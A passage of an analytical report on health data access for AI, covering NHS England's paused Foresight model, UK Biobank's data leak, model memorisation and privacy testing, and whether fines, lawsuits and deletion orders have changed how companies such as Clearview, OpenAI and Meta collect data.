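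The dispute is about whether the project should have been approved. The researchers announced it in May 2025 as a way to predict hospitalisations, heart attacks and new diagnoses. Dr Tomlinson, one of the researchers, told The Independent that the team was predicting COVID-19 outcomes but also testing how well the model predicted death or hospitalisation within a year and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. Some of that could count as COVID-19 research, since infection raises the risk of heart attacks, for example. It is harder to see how testing predictions for more than 1,000 conditions fits a promise to use the data only for the pandemic.

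GPs' leaders said they had not known about the project. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause it and refer itself to the ICO. In early June 2025, NHS England agreed to pause it while its data protection officer carried out a review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. Kamila Hawthorne, who chairs the college, said in a statement that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

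### Who approved Foresight?

medConfidential followed with its complaint in July. NHS England had told the public that its independent Advisory Group for Data reviews such projects, and that a second group with GP members reviews those that use GP data. medConfidential searched both groups' minutes and found no sign that either had considered Foresight before the announcement. An HDR UK board had approved it instead, under an agreement whose entry in NHS England's public register ruled out sub-licensing.

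NHS England's case study describes "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public. Both accounts can be true, because HDR UK's own process did include public members. The best evidence on whether that process was as strict as the one NHS England had promised comes from June 2025. According to the complaint's summary of the official minutes, NHS England then ended the separate approval route and sent HDR UK's pending projects to its own advisory group. The group did not support most of them, although HDR UK had already approved them all.

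medConfidential also disputed the claim that the data was anonymous, which a cabinet minister had made in the press release. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but had left the dates of medical events. A woman who has given birth three times is almost certainly the only patient with those three dates, so a person who knows her children's birthdays could find her record and read every diagnosis in it. NHS England's own director of data access, Michael Chapman, accepted that with such rich data it was "very hard" to be completely certain that nobody could be spotted, in comments that ZME Science quotes.

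The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through medConfidential. Its report *The Adolescent Health Study* says the ICO decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for deciding how the data was used, and that the case against HDR UK did not proceed. The ICO also accepted, on NHS England's word, that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. In September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight from someone who had requested it, according to its log entry, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

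In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which had not yet been peer reviewed. They write that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and measured how well it predicted COVID-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to export even the summary scores, so the paper contains no results. medConfidential asks what the announcement's claims about the model's potential were based on, which is a fair question, since nobody outside the environment had seen a checked result. It also reads the preprint as proof that HDR UK was making the decisions, partly because readers who want access to the data are told to contact HDR UK first. The preprint's description of an approval process that HDR UK ran internally is better evidence than the contact address, which proves little by itself.

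The approval came under outside scrutiny only after the model had been trained, so the purpose rule did not prevent the training. The trusted research environment did limit the consequences, because the data, the model and its predictions were all on NHS England's computers and NHS England could freeze everything with one decision. The project was still paused more than a year later. Nobody could have frozen everything this way after the Royal Free transferred records to DeepMind, because the records had already left the hospital.

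### The COVID-only promise changes

While Foresight was paused, the health secretary widened the permitted uses of the same GP collection through the GPES Data for Consented Research Directions, which took effect on 10 February 2026. The directions require NHS England to share the data with approved studies for any health research, but only for participants who have given explicit consent, or who lack the capacity to decide and can lawfully be included. Jackie Gray, NHS England's director of privacy, set out the details for its board in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*.

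UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were applying for the data. All three recruit people who agree to let researchers follow their health. NHS England audited how each study had obtained consent, and its advisory group reviewed the wording. The studies can pass the data on to other researchers only through a secure data environment. A legal notice now requires GPs to provide the same data for the new purpose, but they do not have to do anything because NHS England already holds the records.

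medConfidential calls this tearing up a promise. It argues that people and GPs accepted the collection in 2020 because it was for an emergency, and in medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* it adds that the change "destroys trust for the next pandemic". GPs had no choice about it.

The official case rests on consent, since everyone whose records move has agreed to share them with a study. Some diagnoses and risk factors also appear only in the GP record, so a study without it gets a distorted picture. NHS England asked for outside opinions this time. In 2025, a group that included the National Data Guardian, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners looked at the audits and was satisfied. Two of those bodies had objected to Foresight.

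medConfidential is right that the government broke its promise, because it said the data was for COVID-19 only and now it isn't. But the people most affected seem to have little to complain about, since they volunteered for health research. Most of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers, under 1% of the number in Foresight's data, signed up before 2011, when they could not have had generative models in mind, and it is debatable how far their consent extends. The Directions would not have made Foresight lawful, since nobody asked the 57 million patients in its data. They do show that a purpose limit set by a minister lasts only as long as ministers want it to, which should worry the other 56 million patients more than the volunteers.

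### UK Biobank's missing check

UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on its volunteers and has let approved researchers around the world use it since 2012. Its case is a harder test of TREs than Foresight because consent was not the problem. UK Biobank (2026) published an unusually frank investigation by its oversight committee in June.

At first, researchers downloaded UK Biobank's coded data to their own computers under a contract that required them to delete it when the project ended. UK Biobank opened an online platform in 2021 and in mid-2024 made it the only way for almost all new projects to work with the data. Every file that UK Biobank supplied was marked non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their own results, and UK Biobank had no system for checking what those results contained. A researcher could copy the patient table, alter it slightly, call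 it a result and download it, with only the contract and some training to prevent this.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download, but three appeared to offer the volunteers' own records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 people.

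UK Biobank compared samples with its own systems and traced them to hospitals with approved projects. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not on the project had used a colleague's login, and a temporary employee had done the same at Tongji Hospital. The third case is still unexplained, because a screenshot in the listing matched a Beijing hospital's project while the dataset matched a Shanghai hospital's. The committee warns that these accounts come largely from the institutions and that it could not verify them independently.

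Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank banned the institutions and, at the government's request, closed the platform to every researcher. It then wrote to about 425,000 volunteers. By 22 May it had received about 1,700 calls and emails about the incident, equivalent to 0.4% of the people it contacted. Few people had withdrawn.

Campaigners had been making a stronger version of the committee's criticism for some time. medConfidential says that many copies of UK Biobank data had already leaked online, and it mocks UK Biobank for claiming to follow the Five Safes while letting researchers take out whatever they liked. The committee's findings support the second point. UK Biobank describes its policies as aligned with all five controls, but it had left out safe outputs, the one that would have caught the thefts. It had relied instead on reviewing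 what researchers published, which would not catch a researcher selling a file.

Closing the platform also does not affect data downloaded under the old rules. Researchers with existing projects could keep working on their own copies until their projects' three-year terms ended. The committee recommends audits to confirm that the copies are deleted. If one copy survives, a developer could train on it and UK Biobank might never find out.

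One safeguard did hold. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed in 2025 to keep GP records off the platform until it had output checks, so the sellers should not have been able to take the newly opened COVID-19 collection.

Recovery has been slow. The committee planned to begin with manual checks and introduce an automated system in early 2027. On 22 October, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote that an outside security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, but the government and the national health data bodies still had to approve reopening. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in November that researchers would return in phases. According to the minutes of a data strategy panel (NHS England, 2026), the government has also been writing guidance on exporting data from secure environments and preparing an audit.

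Inoue's *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) uses the incident to argue that custodians put too much effort into deciding whom to let in and too little into supervising them afterwards. The two English cases only partly fit that argument, because UK Biobank needed better supervision after access, but Foresight needed a proper decision before it.

### Why a model is hard to check

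Suppose the team studying the rare disease has trained a model and wants to take it out of the research environment. The file contains billions of numbers, none of which stands for a patient or a diagnosis, so a checker who looks for rows of patient data won't find any. UK Biobank's planned automatic system may face the same difficulty, because it is designed to look for participant-level data in files.

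A trained model could still contain the records it was trained on. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. At least 604 were copied word for word from its training data, including one that gave a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. A later study by the same group estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. It also found that memorisation increased with the size of the model and with repetition in the data.

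These models were trained on ordinary text, so the rates don't carry over directly to coded medical events. But the mechanism is the same, because a model can get better at predicting the next item either by learning a pattern or by memorizing the sequence. Rare cases are most exposed, since there are few similar patients from whom to learn a pattern.

Checking a model's file size would not rule out hidden data either. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. medConfidential puts UK Biobank's main table at about 20 gigabytes. A dishonest researcher could therefore hide a compressed copy of much of the table in a file that looks like an ordinary model.

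TREs have begun to develop tests for models. Of the two British projects HDR UK lists, GRAIMatter wrote guidelines on releasing models from TREs and SACRO-ML works on semi-automated checks. A common test is a membership attack, in which the tester checks whether the model predicts records it was trained on better than records it wasn't. If the tester can tell the two groups apart much better than by guessing, the model has retained information about individuals.

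For Foresight, such a test would miss the main danger. Its data covered nearly everyone in England, so learning that the woman was in it would tell an attacker almost nothing. The attacker would instead enter what he already knew about her, such as the dates of her children's births, and have the model predict what came next. If it predicted her rare disease, it might be repeating her record or inferring the disease from similar patients, and the tester has to work out which. One way is to train a second model without her record and give it the same prompt. Doing this for each patient isn't feasible with a model trained on 57 million people, so testers can only do it for small samples of patients or with smaller models.

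Passing a test shows only that the attacks the checker tried did not work. Once released, the model stays available to people who develop better attacks later. The UK Biobank committee wants new research on re-identification to account for the next generation of AI models.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on guessing the attack. The team trains the model in a way that limits how much any single record can change the result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and any set S of possible models, the training procedure M must satisfy

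Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less the model can reveal about one person. With ε at 0.1, adding the woman's record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely. With ε at 8, it could make an outcome nearly 3,000 times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee, though real attacks usually reveal much less than the limit allows. Programmers cap each record's influence on every adjustment to the model's parameters and add random noise. They often accept a tiny probability that the guarantee fails.

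The noise reduces accuracy, especially where data is scarcest. If only fifty people in the country have a disease, a method that hides each of them will also hide much of what they have in common. Foresight's researchers wanted whole-population data so that the model would learn about such people. A TRE will struggle to give patients with rare diseases strong privacy protection while also releasing a model that is good at recognising their diseases.

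### Keeping the model inside

The simpler solution is to leave the model in the environment where it was trained. NHS England promised this for Foresight, and Luc Rocher, a senior research fellow quoted by pharmaphorum, welcomed the privacy controls. Researchers using UK Biobank have published work on the same terms. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which describes a system for examining how a disease-prediction model works, is releasing its code, analysis and privacy-screened summary figures, but no individual records.

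medConfidential would make this the general rule. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it argues that researchers can do all their safety testing inside the environment, and that what should leave is the new knowledge. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed during the pandemic that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, helped certain groups of COVID-19 patients. Doctors could read that finding, question it and act on it, and nobody needed a copy of the trial's data.

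That works if the model finds something a person can write down. But a model like Foresight is appealing largely because it can combine hundreds of events in a patient's history into a prediction that no short rule would reproduce. To use it in a clinic, the health service would have to send each patient's record into the environment and send a prediction back. Every prediction would be an output, and they would be produced far too quickly for a person to check. The health service could manage this by running the model as part of its own systems, with limits on who can query it and what they can ask. It would then be operating a medical product that needs a regulator's approval, as well as hosting research.

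### Would frontier developers accept these terms?

Trusted research environments approve particular projects, such as predicting hospital admissions after COVID-19. A frontier developer would therefore first have to name a specific purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have.

The developer would also have to bring its model to the data. Foresight's team could do this easily because anyone can download Llama 2. A frontier developer would have to put a copy of its most valuable secret, its best model, on the health service's computers and trust the health service to guard it. It would also have far less computing power than it is used to, because the environment had no cluster of several graphics processors until Foresight set one up.

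The last condition is the hardest, because the trained model could not leave the NHS. A developer can improve its general model only if it gets the trained weights back and uses them in its product. If the weights stay with the NHS, the company has paid to train a model for the NHS.

The volume of data would not persuade a developer to accept a trusted research environment's terms. If each of Foresight's 10 billion events counts as one token, the collection equals about 0.7% of the text that trained Chinchilla in 2022. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would suit a model of about 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A developer might instead want the information in the data, such as which symptoms came before a diagnosis. The coded events hold only part of that information, and Foresight's researchers still hoped to add clinicians' notes.

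Some companies will accept these terms for other reasons. Amazon and Databricks lent computing to Foresight without seeing the data or the model. Both sell computing, so a working national health model advertises their services. A frontier developer might similarly agree to build, for a fee, a version of its model that only the NHS could use, as companies already do for business customers who won't let their data out. The NHS would benefit from its patients' records, and the developer would not add any of them to its general model.

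Testing might suit developers better than training. A company could put a finished model into the environment, have it predict real patients' outcomes and take out only its scores. A checker can read a page of scores in a few minutes. The company would learn where its model fails and could then find better training data elsewhere, such as from American hospitals or its own users' chats.

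## Have fines, damages and deletion orders changed what companies collect?

A company deciding whether to take data without permission can compare what it would gain with what it would lose if caught. If G is the gain, F the penalty and p the chance of having to pay it, the penalty deters the company when

p × F > G

The same condition determined the outcome of the two-firm game. Real cases give figures for F and rough evidence about p, but estimates of G are mostly guesswork.

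Whether Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* would have deterred it depends on how much it gained by pirating the books. If it gained only the roughly $10 million it saved by not buying them, a 1-in-150 chance of paying the settlement would have been enough. But Anthropic also got the books years earlier than it would have by buying and scanning them. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in the month it settled. If having the books early accounted for 1% of that value, the gain was about $1.8 billion, and even the certainty of paying $1.5 billion would not have deterred it. Anthropic was also a new company when it began downloading pirated books in 2021 and could not have paid such a sum, so it risked only what it had, however large the possible gain.

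Companies in Europe seem unlikely to pay privacy fines. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Courts have annulled or are still reviewing nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that regulators have announced. According to noyb, Ireland has collected 0.6% of the fines it issued to major companies. The GDPR's maximum fine for serious breaches is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, so a large company with a 1.3% chance of the maximum fine would expect to lose about 0.05% of a year's revenue.

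That figure is too low for a famous AI company, because most cases are small complaints and regulators look harder at prominent companies. Still, regulators can pursue few cases. *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26 and issued eight fines under the UK GDPR, totalling £32.4 million.

Delay reduces the deterrent further. If a company discounts future money by 10% a year, a fine it pays ten years later deters it only about 35% to 40% as much as one it pays immediately.

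### Clearview and the fines nobody collected

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool that matches a stranger's face to those photographs. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 (Carter, *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI*). Together these fines come to nearly half of the company's early 2024 valuation of $225 million.

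No regulator has announced collecting any of this money. Clearview has no European office or bank account to seize, and it maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. In April 2025 an Italian commissioner was still working with American authorities to notify the company of Italy's fine, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. Later that year noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

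The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' images and delete those it had. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no power to do so, but a higher tribunal mostly sided with the ICO in October 2025, and Clearview then won permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour, and whether working for foreign police forces takes it outside UK law (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026).

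Clearview seems to fear the deletion order more than the fine. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argued such an order could end its business. That is plausible, because a photograph rarely shows where the person lives, so Clearview would struggle to remove UK residents without removing many other people.

Meanwhile, Clearview AI kept collecting images. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes a database of more than 10 billion faces, and Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* gives a later figure of over 60 billion images. American immigration officers still use Clearview, according to Cushing and Masnick on the blog Techdirt.

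Clearview also faced lawsuits in the United States, where it does have assets, but not enough to cover the potential damages. Illinois law allows at least $1,000 for each person whose face a company records without consent, so a million successful claimants would be owed over four times what Clearview was worth. The lawyers for a nationwide class therefore agreed to take about 23% of the company instead of cash, a stake worth roughly $52 million at the 2024 valuation. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026) explains that the class would be paid if Clearview went public or was liquidated, or if the class's stake was sold.

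Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented objectors, argued that the deal made victims endorse the conduct they had sued over, without requiring Clearview to change that conduct. The Seventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, threw out the deal's approval in July because nobody had represented people from states without special privacy laws, who would have received the least. The court did not object in principle to paying victims in shares, so a similar deal could return, and people who never wanted to be in the database would then profit from its growth.

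### OpenAI's fine and Italy's ban

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, but it was about 0.4% of its worldwide revenue in 2024.

A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, so the court held that Italy should have handed the case over to Ireland. PPC Land describes a warning from the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga that other foreign developers could do the same by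 launching without a European office, then opening one when regulators pursue them, which would move every unfinished case to a single authority. Ireland may also lack power over what OpenAI did before February 2024. A single judge issued the judgment, and a higher court could still overturn it.

OpenAI had changed its practices long before the fine. On 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. Within weeks it published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and added age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban affected OpenAI's revenue immediately, and the company could end it by changing its service.

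Other regulators had similar results without imposing fines. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot. Within days X agreed to stop, and in September it made the commitment permanent, although it covered only posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. Brazil suspended Meta's AI training in July 2024 and threatened a daily fine of only about $9,000 for non-compliance. Meta complied, and withdrew some AI features in Brazil until the regulator accepted a plan with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

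However, these changes mostly concerned how companies asked, and Meta resumed training in Brazil within about two months. A ban also works only if the company wants to stay in the country. Clearview ignored several bans because it had no European customers to lose. Italy has banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek since early 2025, but the ban doesn't remove Italian web pages from its training data.

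### Facebook's $5 billion and Meta's $25 billion

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order about its privacy promises. The case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles for a political consulting firm. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The company's shares rose on the day newspapers reported the settlement, and its revenue grew by 27% in 2019.

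The settlement required Facebook to set up a privacy committee on its board, review new products for privacy risks and get consent for new uses of facial recognition. It put no general limit on how much data Facebook could collect about its own users, which was the main complaint of the two commissioners who voted against it. Facebook had stopped outside apps from collecting data on users' friends by 2015, so the penalty was for a practice that had already ended.

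A far larger penalty came in October 2026, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion over its privacy claims. A jury had found 43 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, and the judge reduced the total from about $220 billion (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). The penalty is about $580 per violation and one-eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta plans to appeal. The case concerned what Facebook told people, so a company could avoid a similar penalty by describing its data collection honestly, without collecting less.

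The judge also found that when Facebook promised to investigate apps like the quiz, it knew it could not enforce deletion of the data they had taken, because it had kept poor records and had not vetted developers. Any order to delete data after someone has copied it faces this problem.

### When each person can sue

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a person's written permission before recording the geometry of their face. Anyone whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. They don't have to prove any further harm, which is the requirement that defeated the American patient who sued over the records his hospital gave Google.

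Texas passed a similar law in 2009 with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The first lawsuit, against Meta, came in 2022. By then, people in Illinois had brought many hundreds of cases because the law there lets individuals sue, even though its penalties are smaller.

Facebook users in Illinois sued the company in 2015 over its use of face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photographs. The class included nearly 7 million people and damages could have been $7 billion to $35 billion, but Facebook settled for $650 million. In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, Facebook shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates, which are strings of numbers that represent a person's features. But it kept DeepFace, the model it had developed to produce the templates.

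The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the shutdown, since Facebook was also under the FTC order and facing much public criticism. The Texas case can't have been a reason, because the state sued three months after the shutdown. Meta settled that case for $1.4 billion in 2024. Better evidence of the lawsuits' effect came later that year, when Meta began testing face recognition again, this time to catch fraudulent adverts that use celebrities' pictures, and left out users in Illinois and Texas.

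The photo storage app Ever gives a clearer comparison. In May 2018 its owner, Everalbum, began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU whether they wanted face recognition. Until April 2019, it switched the feature on for everyone else without giving them a choice. The company and the product were the same, so differences in the law almost certainly explain why only some users were asked.

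A private lawsuit also restricted who Clearview could sell to, though the company kept collecting faces. In 2022 it settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under the Illinois law, agreeing never to sell its database to most private companies in the United States and not to sell it to Illinois police for five years.

Illinois has since softened its law. After the state's highest court ruled that each scan counted as a separate violation, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its fingerprinted employees $17 billion, and in 2024 legislators limited people to one payment each. Cases continue, and a class action over Amazon's virtual make-up try-on tool survived an appeal in December 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025).

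California's wiretapping law, which allows damages of $5,000 per violation, has had a similar effect on health data. Between 2016 and 2019, users of the Flo app recorded their periods, pregnancies and sexual activity. Flo promised confidentiality, but its app included software from Meta and Google that sent some of these details to both companies. In *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc.* (2025), the Northern District of California listed evidence that Meta used the data for advertising and machine learning, and that Meta and Google tried to keep collecting it after Flo sought to remove their software.

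In August 2025 a jury deliberated for about three hours before finding unanimously that Meta had broken the law. The other defendants had already agreed to pay a combined $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* by Labaton Keller Sucharow, the users' law firm. Up to 1.6 million people could claim against Meta, which would come to $8 billion at $5,000 each. *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) put the likely limit lower in August 2026, when the judge had still not set the damages.

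Facebook earned about $139 from an average North American user in 2019. Even if all of that came from data like Flo's, a penalty of $5,000 per person would deter a company that thought it had a 3% chance of paying. Few fines are nearly that large relative to revenue per user.

But Flo had stopped sending the data in early 2019, six years before the verdict, after a newspaper reported the practice. It settled with the FTC in 2021 without a fine. The verdict may have more effect on what companies do next. In November 2026 another California judge allowed four groups of Facebook users to sue together over health data that Meta's tracking tools collected from hospital and clinic websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

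Such laws are harder to apply to general training text. Flo's users could show which software had sent which details to Meta, but the woman who writes about her rare disease on a patients' forum would first have to find out whether a developer had her posts. Lawsuits help here too, because American courts can make a company hand over internal documents. The writers who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* learned the extent of its pirated library this way.

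### Ordering a company to destroy its model

A fine alone lets a company keep the model it trained on unlawful data. To prevent this, the FTC issues model deletion orders, which require the company to destroy the data and, in their usual wording, any models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from it.

In principle this deters much better than a fine. Suppose a developer has a model worth V, and text it took unlawfully accounts for 1% of that value. If it is caught, it loses V. If it isn't, it gains 0.01V. Taking the text is a bad bet whenever

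p × V > (1 − p) × 0.01V

which is true for any chance of being caught above about 1%. The developer could retrain without the disputed text, so its actual loss would be the cost of computing and several months' delay. That is less than V, but it could still be hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

The FTC's best-known orders had much smaller targets:

| Company and year | What it did | What the FTC ordered |
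|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Built personality scores from Facebook data that it obtained by deception | Destroy the data and any algorithms from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and trained on their photographs | Delete the face data and the models |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without parents' consent | Pay $1.5 million; delete the data and any models from it |
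| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Delete the images and any models from them; stop using the technology for security for five years |

These orders had little effect on the companies' businesses. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt in 2018, before the FTC issued its order. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had stopped using face recognition in 2020 and had bought the technology from other companies. Everalbum had closed its app, renamed itself Paravision and continued selling face recognition to other companies. Its chief executive said its newest model already used none of the app's photographs.

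The FTC mostly has to take a company's word that it has complied with a deletion order. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC can demand records, and a company that breaks an order risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. But inspectors can't search every hard drive a company uses, and a forbidden model is easy to rename. A developer could also use the old model's answers to train a new one before deleting it. The order covers models developed "in whole or in part" from the users' data, which might include the new model, but I know of no court that has tested this.

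No deletion order is known to have reached a frontier model. The closest is probably a 2023 order that required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. Frontier developers are harder to reach partly because the FTC usually gets these orders in settlements. A small company will give up a minor model to end a case, but a frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake would fight in court. Another reason is that the FTC's main power covers unfair or deceptive practices. Everalbum broke a promise to its users, whereas a developer that copies a public forum has usually made no promise to the forum's members. A judge might also think it excessive to destroy a model that millions of people use because a tiny share of its text was unlawful.

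Copyright law separately lets American judges order the destruction of infringing copies, and newspapers suing OpenAI have asked the court to order its models destroyed. Anthropic kept its models after *Bartz* ended.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and investigations that might burden AI innovation. That December the agency cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. The order did not involve deleting a model, but its cancellation suggests that the FTC is unlikely to seek the deletion of a leading one. The agency still brings children's privacy cases, including one that Disney settled for $10 million in 2025.

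European regulators can also order a company to delete a model, but they have used bans, commitments and fines against AI developers instead. The Cross-Border Data Forum says they have issued many guidance documents but almost no formal decisions. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO is investigating whether Grok uses personal data lawfully, which gives it a chance to take a harder line.

### Can a model forget?

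Machine unlearning could make deletion orders less drastic by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. If it worked reliably, a developer could remove the woman's posts without rebuilding the whole model.

The only sure way to remove data from a model is still to retrain without it. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing the computation by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. With ten parts, a developer removing one person's record retrains only the model trained on it, which takes about a tenth of the computation. But each model learns from only a tenth of the text, which by the original Chinchilla formula raises the data-dependent part of its error by about 90%. Combining the models' answers offsets some of this increase, but probably too little for a frontier developer.

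Other methods adjust the finished model. A common one briefly trains it to do worse on the unwanted text while doing as well as before on everything else. Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight such methods in 2024 on models with 7 billion parameters, using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most methods stopped the models from repeating passages, but they often made the models worse overall and worked poorly for large removals or successive requests. Only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data.

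Models often retain information after unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning methods designed to protect a model's general ability left about 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. When they rounded the model's parameters to fewer digits, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding cancelled most of the change.

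Companies can also filter a model's answers, for instance by stopping it from printing a particular person's name. This protects that person from other users unless someone gets around the filter, but it doesn't change the model.

Checking whether a record's influence has been removed from a model is as hard as removing it. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training on different datasets can produce practically the same parameters, so nobody can prove from the parameters alone that a record was or wasn't used. An inspector would have to examine the training process, including a reliable log of every file used.

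Deletion orders are meant to stop developers from benefiting from unlawful data. As of 2026, unlearning can reduce the risk that a model repeats a known passage or fact, but a developer can't use it to show a regulator that the benefit has ended.

### Which penalties changed conduct

| Case | Sum and relative size | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, FTC, 2019 | $5 billion; 9% of annual revenue | Internal reviews, but no general limit on collection |
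| Facebook, Illinois, 2021 | $650 million; 0.8% of annual revenue | Deleted face templates the same year |
| Clearview, EU fines, 2022–24 | About €96 million; nearly half its value | Little; the database kept growing |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | €15 million; 0.4% of annual revenue (annulled) | Opt-out from training, after the earlier ban |
| Anthropic, *Bartz*, 2025 | $1.5 billion; about 30% of annual revenue | Destroyed pirated files; had already begun buying books |
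| Meta, New Mexico, 2026 | $25 billion; 12% of annual revenue (appeal planned) | Nothing yet |

The Illinois case is more closely linked to Facebook's decision to delete data than the FTC case is, even though Facebook paid the FTC over seven times as much as it paid its Illinois users. The FTC penalty was a single cost for past conduct. Under the Illinois law, each new user whose face Facebook recorded without permission could have added another claim, so the potential cost would have kept growing until Facebook stopped.

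Private lawsuits mattered because they did not depend on a regulator's budget or priorities. Texas had the higher penalty per violation but went 13 years without a case. Private suits take years and are weakest against companies that can't pay, such as Clearview, so they mainly influence other companies considering the same practice.

Bans on processing worked faster than other remedies. Italy's ban on ChatGPT and Brazil's order to Meta produced changes within weeks. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a judgment six years later concerns a model nobody uses any more, while a ban can keep data out of the next one. But regulators tended to lift these bans once a company had improved its notices and opt-outs, which most people never use.

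These cases are few, and several of the companies may have changed for other reasons, such as bad publicity. The clearest effects are on faces and health records, where a person can show what a company took and a law sets the amount owed. The largest payment so far for ordinary text, in *Bartz*, was for pirated copies, not for training.

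## Which changes to the rules would alter developers' incentives?

Regulators have mostly tried to deter unlawful collection by raising F, the penalty in the condition p × F > G. Several proposals would instead raise p, the chance that a developer has to pay, or lower G, the gain from taking data without permission. Others would make lawful data easy enough to get that taking data unlawfully would hardly be worth the risk.

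### Publishing what went into a model

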